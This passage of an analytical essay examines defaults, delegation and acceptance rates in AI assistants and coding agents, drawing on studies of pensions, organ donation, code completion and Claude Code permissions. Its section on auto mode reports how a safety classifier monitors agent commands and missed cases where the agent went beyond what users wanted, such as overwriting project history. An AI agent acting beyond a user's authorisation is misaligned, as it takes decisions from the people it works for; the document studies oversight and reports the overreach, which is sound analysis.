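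The evidence that people are content with defaults is mixed. Sunstein cites a study of end-of-life care by George Loewenstein and colleagues, who told people that a default was in place and that someone had chosen it because defaults affect decisions. This made essentially no difference to what people did. The result would look the same whether they were happy with the default or still avoiding a painful subject. Sunstein also cites a study by Jeffrey Brown and colleagues that found more regret among people who had gone with a default than among those who had made an active choice.

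In many cases he prefers simplified active choosing, which means asking people whether they want to choose or to rely on the default. A phone company could ask customers whether they want to pick their own settings or take those that seem to work best for people like them. An assistant could ask the tenant, "Do you want to decide how to answer the increase, or shall I write what most tenants in your position send?" A tenant who picks the second option has delegated the decision, because they know there is a decision to make and have said who should make it.

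Sunstein admits that deciding whether to choose or accept the default is also a choice, and that some people would rather not make it. A phone company can ask customers once for all its settings, but a single request to a coding agent involves many unrelated decisions, and nobody would answer a question about each. Whoever sets the defaults therefore still selects the few decisions worth asking about.

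An institution can also insist on an answer with more or less force. Australia penalises people who do not vote. A state can refuse a driving licence to anyone who has not said whether they will be an organ donor. Shops sell nothing to customers who choose nothing. Sunstein sees more coercion where people cannot easily do without what is withheld, and he suggests that public institutions should hesitate to withhold it if it also has little to do with the question. Holding back the rent letter until the tenant picks "accept" or "contest" is mild by these measures, since the letter depends on the answer. Holding it back until the tenant has set their data-sharing preferences would exploit their need for the letter to get an unrelated decision.

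There may be decisions that people cannot hand over at all. Sunstein mentions selling oneself into slavery, formally giving one's vote to someone else, and letting others settle one's religion or choice of spouse. He leaves open how large this group is. Replying to a landlord hardly belongs in it, but deciding whether to stay in a home comes closer for a tenant with nowhere else to go.

Sunstein's own survey results suggest that people are choosier about delegating than his argument might lead readers to expect. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014), a draft of a longer article from the same year, reports asking people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses data on past purchases to buy things for customers without waiting for an order. Most people, though not all, preferred to choose for themselves.

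Some of them may have expected the seller to get things wrong. Sunstein suggests that the strongest reason for requiring shoppers to choose actively is that no one can reliably predict what they will buy. If so, this objection should fade as predictions improve. Others may have wanted to choose for themselves even if the seller would have picked the same book, and better predictions would not satisfy them. Sunstein cites experiments by Björn Bartling and colleagues in which people valued the right to decide for its own sake.

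### When to ask and when to assume

The published version of *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) proposes deciding between a default and a question largely by comparing the cost of making decisions with the cost of errors. An AI assistant faces this comparison whenever a request leaves something open, because it can ask the user or make an assumption.

Suppose a question takes the user 20 seconds to read and answer, and 5 percent of users still get something they did not want because they misread the question or did not know the answer. Each error takes 10 minutes to fix. Asking then takes an average of 0.33 minutes for the question and 0.5 minutes for fixing errors, or about 0.83 minutes per user. Applying a default without asking takes an average of 10 minutes multiplied by the share of users for whom the default is wrong, so it saves time only if that share is below about 8 percent.

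More generally, let *t* be the time a question takes, *q* the share of errors that remain after asking, *p* the share of users for whom the default is wrong, and *C* the cost of an error. Assuming is cheaper when

*p* < *q* + *t*/*C*

With *t* at 20 seconds and *q* at 5 percent, the threshold depends on how serious an error is.

| Cost of one error | Assuming is cheaper if the default is wrong for fewer than |
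|---|---|
| 1 minute | 38% of users |
| 10 minutes | 8.3% |
| 1 hour | 5.6% |
| 10 hours | 5.1% |

An assistant can reasonably guess when errors are trivial, even if it is often wrong. If errors are serious, the 20 seconds hardly matter, so the assistant should ask whenever a question would reduce errors at all. A question the tenant cannot answer, such as whether the notice is lawful, wastes time however serious the errors are.

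An assistant can make an assumption for some users and ask others. Suppose it can tell from the conversation which users belong to a group for whom its assumption is wrong only 2 percent of the time. This group makes up 80 percent of users, and for the other 20 percent the assumption is wrong 30 percent of the time. The average error rate is 7.6 percent, so assuming for everyone takes slightly less time on average than asking everyone, 0.76 minutes against 0.83. If the assistant assumes for the first group and asks the second, the average drops to about 0.33 minutes. A pension form cannot do this because every employee gets the same question.

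Current products seem to ask users few questions. In Ong and Vikati's tests, Claude Code asked a clarifying question in under 6 percent of its responses. The tests recorded what the agent picked but not how often the pick was wrong for the user, so Sunstein's test cannot be used to judge whether the agent asked too rarely or about as often as it should. OpenAI's guidance is that a model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive. This roughly follows Sunstein's test, since a matter is unclear when *p* is high and expensive when *C* is high.

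Stating the assumption is often better than either alternative. The tenant can read a line above the letter, such as "I have assumed you want to accept the increase", in perhaps three seconds and learn that there was something to decide. But this works only if the tenant reads the line, and a question they must answer before the letter goes out is harder to miss.

The total time lost also doesn't show who loses it. Among 100 users, asking takes 20 seconds from each. If the assistant assumes an answer instead and is wrong 6 percent of the time, the total is lower, but six people lose 5 minutes each and the rest lose nothing. These may be the same people every time, if their circumstances are unusual. A designer who cares about them might have the assistant ask even when assuming loses less time in total.

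Sunstein writes in his draft that people learn and develop their own preferences and values by choosing, a benefit of asking that this arithmetic leaves out. Asking may also save the user time later. If a tenant's answer serves for ten similar letters, the question takes an average of two seconds per letter, and the threshold falls from 8.3 to 5.3 percent. But the answer then works as a default for the other nine letters, and the tenant may have changed their mind by the last.

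The test can show that a default is efficient without showing that the user decided anything. If the assistant assumes that tenants want to accept and is right about 95 percent of them, most tenants benefit from not being asked, but none of them has delegated the decision. The default-setter has also estimated the error rate and decided how bad an error is. Those two judgments determine whether the assistant tells users about a decision at all.

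### What happens when people have to decide

An administrative accident shows what people do when they have to answer. Until November 1997, a large American financial company required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. It then switched to a telephone system, and employees who did not call stayed out of the plan. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared about 2,200 people hired in early 1997 with about 2,300 hired in early 1998.

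After three months, 69 percent of the employees who had to decide were in the plan, compared with 41 percent of those who had to phone to join. The employees who had to phone took 30 months to reach 69 percent. The gap between the two groups was 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

The company did not assign people to the two systems at random. It also made the plan more attractive when it introduced the telephone line, for example by allowing employees to borrow from their accounts, so the true effect of requiring a decision may be larger than the measured one. But some people may find it easier to fill in a form than to ring a number, and Carroll and colleagues had no data to separate this from the effect of having to decide.

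Requiring employees to choose apparently did not make their answers careless, at least on how much to save. Allowing for differences in pay, age, sex and marital status, employees who had to decide in their first month picked about the same contribution rates as the others had reached after 30 months. Their rates also showed less unexplained variation, whereas one would expect more if people were writing down any number to get rid of the form. Carroll and colleagues concede that lower variation could also mean that people took less account of their private circumstances. Still, the form seems mostly to have brought forward a decision that employees would have made anyway.

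Even this arrangement had a default. The company treated employees who did not return the form as having declined, but it did not advertise this. Only 5 percent failed to return it, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms and the personnel office sent reminders. People can therefore experience a choice as compulsory even when there is no penalty for ignoring it.

Carroll and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when to require a decision. Changing a default takes more effort in some weeks than in others, so waiting for a quiet week can be sensible. But people who give too much weight to the present wait too long. In the model, an employee acts as soon as the effort *c* falls below some limit *c**. Each week at the wrong rate costs *L*, and the employee's expected total loss *φ* satisfies

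*φ* = E(*c* | *c* < *c**) P(*c* < *c**) + (*L* + *φ*) P(*c* > *c**)

The first part covers the case where the employee acts this week, and the second covers the case where they wait, lose *L* and face the same decision again.

Suppose that changing the rate takes between 15 and 105 minutes depending on the week, with every value equally likely, and that each week of delay loses the employee the equivalent of 18 minutes. An employee who weighs present and future equally acts in any week when the change takes less than 72 minutes, and expects to lose 54 minutes overall. An employee who gives future losses only half weight waits for a week when it takes less than 43 minutes, and expects to lose 68. If the company makes both act in the first week, each loses 60 minutes on average, which leaves the first employee 6 minutes worse off and the second about 8 minutes better off.

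In this model, requiring a decision is best when people procrastinate badly, especially if they also want very different things. When they want similar things and procrastinate little, a default in the middle of the range is best. When they want different things and procrastinate only mildly, a default near one end can be best, because people whose ideal is far from it opt out at once and those whose ideal is close to it lose little by waiting. This conflicts with Sunstein and Thaler's suggestion that a good default minimises the number of people who opt out.

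Procrastination is a weaker reason to make people choose for a single AI reply than for a pension. A tenant who asks an assistant for a letter wants it today, so asking them how it should be written does not prevent months of delay. The argument is stronger for settings that people mean to review one day, such as what an assistant may do with their mailbox.

The model also assumes that employees know better than the company what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is plausible for how much to save but not for which funds to buy, where many people know little and choose badly. They note that after the company Madrian and Shea studied began enrolling new staff automatically, staff not covered by the new system moved money towards the default fund but did not move towards the default contribution rate. These staff seem to have treated the default fund, but not the default rate, as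 advice.

An employer could therefore require employees to choose a contribution rate but give them a default fund. Similarly, a coding agent could ask the shop owner whether to sell subscriptions but decide for itself where to store payment records. Many decisions are harder to separate this way. Choosing a payment company, for example, looks technical but also determines the shop's fees.

### Choice engines and the use of judgment

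Carroll and colleagues consider employees who have a fixed menu and an outside expert who knows little about any one of them. Sunstein's more recent *Liberal AI* (2026) considers an adviser that knows the individual well. It defends AI "choice engines" that help people who are poorly informed or whose biases lead them to choices that leave them worse off later. Someone who always buys the cheapest fridge and then pays too much for electricity might get a recommendation that includes the running costs. The system can tailor its advice, so people who want different things don't all get the same default, and the person can still buy any fridge.

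Sunstein presents this as consistent with the liberal tradition of Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both based freedom of choice largely on what individuals know. He sees no conflict between AI and liberalism if a system can supply the knowledge people lack while they keep the final say. He acknowledges that self-interested or badly informed companies could use choice engines to exploit people, and wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. Sunstein (2024) also warns in *Brave New World?* that choice engines may show behavioural biases themselves. He allows that they might require people, not just nudge them, to take account of harm to others, a requirement that may be justified but that people could not opt out of.

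In *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute essay that doubts whether an opt-out protects people, Brendan McCord starts from a different reading of Mill. For Mill, perception, judgment and moral preference develop only when people make choices, as muscles develop with use. Someone who accepts a good recommendation for a car gets a good car but no practice in working out what matters to them. McCord thinks that doing this once does little harm, but that after ten years of doing it for every significant choice, people could still reject a recommendation but would no longer have the judgment to know when they should.

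McCord makes a parallel point about Hayek. Sunstein treats the knowledge that markets use as something a computer might collect more efficiently. In McCord's reading, much of that knowledge arises only when people try things, bear the consequences and adjust, so a system that decides for them would leave less to collect.

McCord's other main argument is about who sets the standard of a good choice. A choice engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". Someone has to decide whether a late-night snack is a lapse of self-control or one of the pleasures of the day. McCord thinks the system will decide, and that people who follow its advice will gradually adopt its standard and feel that they are becoming more rational. Eventually their wants would match its recommendations, so surveying satisfied users could not show whose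 standard had prevailed.

The argument about standards is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on any decline in ability and it identifies a decision that users rarely see. McCord overstates it by treating the outcome as inevitable. A user can tell the system that the snack is not a mistake, and a designer can check recommendations against what people choose once they have the relevant facts and a week to think. But both remedies require someone to notice that the word "bias" involves a judgment about how to live. And if people have no stable ranking of their options, as Hausman argued in his objection to *Nudge*, there may be no fact about what an unbiased version of them would choose.

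There is less evidence for the claim that judgment decays. McCord cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower in an exam without it. This supports the view that people who get answers from a machine fail to acquire a skill, but it does not show that adults lose judgment they already have. Solving exam problems is also unlike deciding what one wants from a car or a job. The other studies he cites found that people misjudged how much AI had helped them or how well they had performed with it. That is a reason to distrust users' own reports, but the studies did not measure whether users' judgment got worse.

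McCord's argument also applies to human advisers. People have long left their taxes to accountants and, as Sunstein points out of marriages, their holiday plans to their spouses, and few people think this has ruined their ability to choose. Delegating some decisions frees time for others that can exercise the same faculties. Some choices don't exercise those faculties anyway. Someone who has to choose between two unfamiliar pension funds and ticks the first learns nothing about what they value. McCord could answer that an accountant handles one part of life, whereas a choice engine could advise on nearly all of it. Because of this difference, the danger depends on how much people delegate and for how long.

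Sunstein's defence has a gap in the same place. He assesses whether the person is better off and whether every option remains open, and he can apply both standards to each decision separately. Every decision could meet both standards, and the person could still end up having handed over their life without ever deciding to do so.

### Deciding to delegate and drifting into it

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described how people can commit to something without deciding to. Her essay *Big Decisions* (2006) concerns choices that change the person who makes them, such as whether to have children. She calls it "opting" when someone makes such a choice knowingly, aware that it is hard to reverse and that the life not chosen will stay on their mind. In "drifting", a person makes small decisions without recognising that they add up to a commitment.

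Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. For example, a system ranks several careers and the person applies for the top one, which looks like a decision from outside. But the ranking has already settled what counts as realistic or successful, which the person may never have examined. Ji stresses that the difference lies in how someone enters a future, not how it turns out, since people can drift into a life they enjoy or deliberately choose one they regret. The paper is a philosophical argument and does not measure how often this happens.

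Ji writes about careers and other life-shaping decisions, and a letter about rent doesn't call for the same seriousness. But the contrast is still useful when an assistant writes all of someone's letters. Suppose a tenant asks for a draft in January and edits it carefully. By March they only skim the drafts, by May they send them unread, and in June they connect the assistant to their mailbox because copying text has become a nuisance. In September the assistant agrees to a rent increase. Each step was small and reasonable, but the tenant never considered whether an AI should decide what they pay for their home.

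Another tenant decides in January that the assistant may answer the landlord about repairs and appointments for a year, but must ask before agreeing to any payment. Both tenants may use the same product and send the same letters for months. But the first has mostly just stopped making decisions, whereas the second has chosen not to choose, in Sunstein's sense.

*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) lists taking small steps among the sensible ways of deciding how to decide, along with following a rule, delegating, and picking an option without weighing it. Someone unsure about an assistant might well start by having it write drafts, then extend its role as it proves reliable. This differs from drifting because the person treats each extension as something they could refuse, and looks at how the last one went before agreeing to the next.

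A rule keeps more of the decision with the user than a delegation does, because it settles individual cases almost completely in advance. A tenant who tells the assistant to reject any rent increase above 3 percent has already decided what happens to a 5 percent increase, while one who says "do what seems best" has only chosen to let the assistant decide. Programmers face the same difference when they give a coding agent standing approval, which may cover one harmless command or every command it tries to run.

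The scope of a delegation therefore affects how much of the outcome the user can claim as their own. If the tenant hands over "my post", they are thinking of the letters they usually get and may not have considered a rent increase, so it would be odd to say that they chose to accept one. If they hand over "the rent negotiation, up to £900", they foresaw this kind of outcome and set a limit to it. Even then the assistant settles the figure, and in Aghion and Tirole's terms the tenant has given up formal as well as real authority within that limit. The tenant chose to delegate, but what the assistant then decides is the tenant's own choice only as far as they could have foreseen it.

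Other parties may benefit from broad delegation. *Second-Order Decisions* describes an industry that fears losing in the legislature and argues for leaving the matter to a delegate who may be easier to influence. A payment company might prefer that shop owners leave the choice to a coding agent if it can influence what the agent reads more easily than it can persuade thousands of owners.

A delegation can also outlast the reasons for it. The tenant who agreed in January to let the assistant accept small rent increases may have lost their job by June, and a new version of the model may write different letters from the one they tried. An instruction with no end date stays in force through both changes, and a user who has forgotten it is in much the same position as someone who never gave it, though whether their silence counts as consent is a separate question. An assistant could ask again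 after a year, or whenever the model changes. This would impose some of the burden of choosing that Sunstein describes, but one question a year is a much smaller burden than a question in every letter.

To revoke a delegation, users have to know what the assistant has been deciding, so a record of its letters matters as much as the right to stop them. They also need another way to handle the task. Ji notes that people with good advisers and room for mistakes can treat an AI recommendation as one opinion among several, while for someone without them it may be the only guide. A tenant with a friend at a housing charity can take back the correspondence right away. A tenant who knows nothing about rents and has let the assistant deal with the landlord for five years has the same right, but would probably start by asking the assistant what to write.

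## What does an acceptance rate show about who decided?

An acceptance rate is the share of an AI's suggestions or requests that users accept, and software can count it automatically. A high rate doesn't necessarily show that the AI makes most of the decisions, because people can accept the same output for very different reasons.

An acceptance rate doesn't show whether the people who accepted a draft made the decision themselves. Suppose four tenants each send an AI assistant's draft agreeing to a 3 percent rent increase. The first has checked the lease and local rents and agrees with the draft, so this tenant made the decision. The second knows little about rents but has a reason to accept the assistant's authority, because its earlier letters turned out well. The third sends the draft unread. The fourth decided in January to leave small increases to the assistant, and presses send only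 because the software requires it. The acceptance rate is 100 percent, and it would be the same if all four had sent the draft unread.

A draft with a high acceptance rate can also change very few outcomes. If 90 of 100 tenants send a draft that accepts a rent increase, and 85 would have accepted it in a letter of their own, the draft changed the outcome for about 5. A less popular draft can change more. If 40 tenants send it and only 10 would have written something similar, it changed the outcome for about 30. These are net figures, since a draft could lead eight more tenants to accept and three to refuse. They also measure only outcomes. Some of the 85 may have accepted the assistant's authority in Simon's sense, by sending the draft without examining its merits, even though this made no difference to their rent.

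### Comparing two defaults

Clicks alone cannot show what people would have done otherwise. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, estimate this by comparing two groups of people who face opposite defaults. Call *Y*₁ the share who choose an option when it is the default, and *Y*₀ the share who choose it when the alternative is. As with the drivers in Sunstein and Thaler's invented example, *Y*₀ is then the share who would choose the option either way and 1 − *Y*₁ the share who would turn it down either way, while the default settles the choice for everyone else:

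share whose choice the default settles = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

support for the option among the rest = *Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁)

In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 82 percent agreed to be organ donors when that was the default and 42 percent when it was not. The default therefore determined the answer for 40 percent. Another 42 percent would donate under either default and 18 percent would refuse under either, so among people whose answer did not depend on the default, support was 42 out of 60, or 70 percent. The 82 percent figure alone does not show that nearly half of those who agreed would not have been donors under the opposite default.

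The calculation needs four assumptions:

- What people want does not depend on which option is the default. This was false of the Google users who came to prefer Bing after using it as their default.
- The two groups are alike, apart from chance differences. Random assignment ensures this.
- People who would choose the same thing under either default choose what they want. This fails if they make the same mistake both times, as a saver might who always gives too little weight to the future.
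- Nobody chooses an option just because it is not the default. If some people do, *Y*₁ − *Y*₀ undercounts the people whom the default affects, and the figure for support is too close to 50 percent.

The formula gives no information about what the people who follow the default want. In the donor experiment, support in the whole group could be between 42 percent, if none of the people who followed the default wanted to donate, and 82 percent, if all of them did. Goldin and Reck warn against assuming that people who follow a default resemble everyone else, since they may follow it because they have little at stake.

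In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 79 percent of the group without a default agreed to donate. If that figure reflects what people really want, more than nine in ten of the default-followers (37 of 40) wanted to donate, compared with seven in ten of the others. The experiment was small, but Goldin and Reck found a similar pattern in pension records, where employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to favour joining the plan.

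An AI product that proposes the same thing to everyone provides data on *Y*₁ but not *Y*₀. The acceptance rate is therefore only an upper limit on the share of users for whom the default decided the outcome. If 90 percent of users accept, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent.

### What Claude Code's users approved

Anthropic has published figures that help separate agreement from inattention. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. If the user did nothing, the command did not run. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

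Neither figure proves that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A user who stops all ten and approves everything else has an acceptance rate of 99.0 percent, while a user who stops only one has a rate of 99.9 percent.

Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did not agree to everything. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, such as take card payments through Stripe, and a shop owner may well have an opinion about that. Fewer people have an opinion about a single command halfway through the work. Some of the rejections may have been requests for changes rather than decisions to abandon the plan.

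To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

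The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people with real code at risk might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline during a session may be partly because people who approve without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Even the early figure is so low that most of these approvals can hardly have involved a judgement about the command.

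Some users had chosen to see fewer permission prompts or none. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. These choices look more like a wish to delegate than inattention, because they take a deliberate step. They also affect the acceptance rate, which covers only the prompts users still see.

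People who delegate in this way can still keep control. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, and users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more often, with the rate rising from 5 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to about 9 percent. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong.

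That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which give them more reason to interrupt. Not every interruption overrules the agent, either. In a sample of 500,000, about 32 percent supplied missing context or corrections, while 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Still, anyone who looked only at approvals would have seen users delegating more and more, and missed the rise in interruptions.

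The agent also returns some decisions to the user by stopping to ask. In 35 percent of these pauses, Claude offered a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### How automated review became the default

Anthropic concluded that manual review protected users less than it seemed to. Its alternative, auto mode, uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to check potentially risky actions and block those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 (89 percent) of the 1,053 commands that the testers had seen. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through only 6 that testers had refused.

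Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most paid individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen a different setting. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Large organisations got more say than individuals. Auto mode was optional for them at first, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before making it the default.

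The default in the strict sense, meaning what happens if the user does nothing, has therefore reversed. A command used to wait, and now it runs unless the classifier blocks it or the user interrupts.

Users had formal authority over each command under the old system, but the testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous ones, so real authority often lay with the agent. Auto mode gives the classifier the right to approve individual commands, and Anthropic writes most of the classifier's instructions. One part, which is the same for everyone, covers how the classifier should work out what a command does and whether the user authorised it. Users can edit the lists of what to trust, block and allow as an exception. They can also leave auto mode at any time, but while they stay in it, Claude Code suspends their broadest permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python command.

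For people who had been clicking through prompts, the change mostly moved real authority from the agent to Anthropic's rules. People who had read every prompt carefully gave up more, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change to the code has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier has therefore also taken over part of interpreting what the user meant.

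The 97 percent approval rate alone would have been a poor reason for this change. The planted commands are better evidence, although they come from Anthropic, which benefits when its agents can work longer without interruption. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier would still have let 11 percent of the planted commands through.

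Asking less often might have left users with more of the decision. But even early in a session, the testers stopped only about 17 percent of dangerous commands, so fatigue explains just part of the problem. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that what people are asked to approve also matters.

### What happens after the click

Acceptance rates are much lower in code completion, where an AI suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 400 developers at a business-data company. They accepted 33 percent of Copilot's suggestions and 20 percent of the lines of code it offered.

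Acceptance rates depend heavily on when the software makes a suggestion. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that withholds a suggestion when the programmer's typing and other activity indicate that they would probably ignore it. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4 to 34.2 percent, although the filter never examined the code. Only nine developers used the tool regularly, and the filter cannot explain the whole rise. Even if developers would have rejected every one of the reported 35 percent of suggestions it withheld, the rate would have reached only about 28 percent. Still, any product can raise its acceptance rate by withholding suggestions that people would have rejected, even if they make the same decisions about the rest.

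*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses a different main measure, the share of the code's characters that came from completion. This at least shows how much text the AI supplied, but a programmer may later delete or rewrite that text. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the initial acceptance rate misleading for that reason, and reports 49.1 percent on a stricter measure.

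An acceptance rate can change a great deal depending on whether it includes suggestions that people accept and then edit. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded how 55 programming students responded to one-line suggestions. On average, a student accepted 18 suggestions unchanged, accepted another 18 and immediately modified them, and ignored 36. The acceptance rate is about 50 percent if it includes the modified suggestions and about 25 percent if it does not.

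Hutchison and colleagues also planted suggestions that did not fit what the student was doing, such as one that made a counter go down instead of up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the planted ones (rank correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the planted suggestions too. But accepting nearly everything is a sign that a student is not judging each suggestion.

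Habit seems to matter among professionals as well. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 interactions from 113 developers at a large technology company. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they and others on the same project had accepted many before. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference. A model given these histories and the software version, but not the suggestion itself, predicted the developer's response with 92 percent accuracy on a balanced set of acceptances and rejections. Some developers may accept more suggestions because the tool handles their kind of work well, so this does not prove that they accept them without thinking.

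Coding agents leave a longer record of what users keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Users saved only 59 percent of the agents' code to their projects. In 46 percent of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. About 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code, whose users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The two groups of users differ, but the contrast suggests that people often approve an agent's steps and then object to the result.

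The share of code that survives is hard to interpret too. It was 65 percent in sessions where the agent wrote almost everything that the user saved. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean that the agent's code was better or that users examined it less. A count of lines also gives every line the same weight. The shop owner could rewrite half of the checkout page without changing the choice of Stripe, which determines the shop's fees.

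### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

An AI can also change how people judge evidence without making them more or less accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. A control group had no help. Three groups saw an AI's recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70 percent of the time.

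Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present.

To see how both can be true, suppose the theme is present in 50 of 100 puzzles. A cautious person finds it in 30 of those 50 and wrongly reports it in 10 of the others, which makes 70 correct answers. A less cautious person finds it in 40 and wrongly reports it in 20, which also makes 70. Benk and Miller measured caution with the criterion *c* from signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people distinguish a signal from noise:

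*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of real themes a person finds, *F* is the share of false ones they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The cautious person has a *c* of 0.29 and the less cautious person has a *c* of −0.29. In the experiment, a recommendation alone lowered *c* by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group.

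The kind of mistake people make matters little in a word puzzle but a great deal in Benk and Miller's example of a forensic analyst who searches thousands of files for a suspect. If a software recommendation leads analysts to declare a match on less evidence, they miss fewer guilty people and accuse more innocent ones, and their overall accuracy may stay the same. Whoever designed the software to show that recommendation has then influenced who gets accused.

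The participants were members of the public, and each judged only 20 puzzles. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they were no more cautious than the rest. That is weak evidence about trained analysts. People who worked without a recommendation also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

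### An experiment that would tell

Acceptance rates overstate how much authority passes to the AI when people would have chosen the same thing anyway, or when they later change what they accepted. They understate it when users never see a decision, when a suggestion changes how much evidence people require, or when it influences people who reject it, as in the autocomplete experiments.

A company could test how much its assistant decides by randomly dividing tenants who ask for help replying to a rent increase into three groups. The first would get a draft that accepts the increase, the second would get a draft that contests it, and the third would write their own letters. The company would then compare the letters tenants send and, if possible, their rents six months later. It should get the tenants' consent first, because contesting the increase might annoy the landlord.

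Suppose 90 percent of tenants accept the increase when given a draft letter accepting it, 60 percent when given one contesting it, and 85 percent when they write their own. Compared with no draft, the accepting draft changes the outcome for 5 tenants in 100. A company that uses it can truthfully say that it barely changes what tenants do, even though the company's choice between the two drafts decides the outcome for 30 in 100. Of the other 70, who would make the same choice with either draft, 60 accept, or 86 percent.

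The same design would work for the shop owner's coding agent. The agent could pick Stripe for half of its users and a suitable rival for the other half, and the company could check which one each shop uses six months later. The company could also vary whether the agent mentions the choice, to see how many owners override a pick only when they know about it.

This comparison would not show why people follow the default. The company could put a harmless but obvious mistake in a few drafts to find out how many tenants read them, and correct it before the letters go out. It could also ask some tenants beforehand whether they would rather decide for themselves, to find out how many want to delegate. Goldin and Reck also suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that makes people more likely to follow a default but does not change what they want. If some tenants follow the draft only when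 they are in a hurry, letters from similar tenants who have more time show what the hurried ones would have preferred.

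## How does the cost of refusing shift the decision?

A tenant in a hurry may send an AI-drafted letter that they would have rewritten on a quiet evening. They want the same thing on both days, but have less time to change the letter when they are busy. A friction asymmetry is a difference in time, effort or risk between accepting an output and overriding it. Anyone who can widen that difference can change what people end up with without changing the default.

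Overriding the assistant's draft can burden the tenant in five ways. They have to notice that the letter settles a question. They have to check whether it settles it well, which may mean finding the lease and looking up local rents. If it doesn't, they have to write a new letter or explain to the assistant what to change. They may have to justify the change, perhaps to a flatmate who thinks the assistant knows best. And if the landlord reacts badly to a letter the tenant wrote, the tenant can't blame the assistant, as they could have if they had sent its draft.

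People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw the AI's explanation followed its mistakes as often as people who saw only its answer. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced these errors because checking it took much less work than solving the maze. People also made fewer of these errors when explanations were easier to understand or when correct answers paid more.

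This may be why explanations did so little for the clinicians who worked with a biased AI. Checking an explanation of a scan can take as much expertise as reading the scan. Maze solutions are also unusually easy to check, since anyone can follow a proposed route to the exit, while a tenant has no equally quick way to check a letter.

### How far a default can pull

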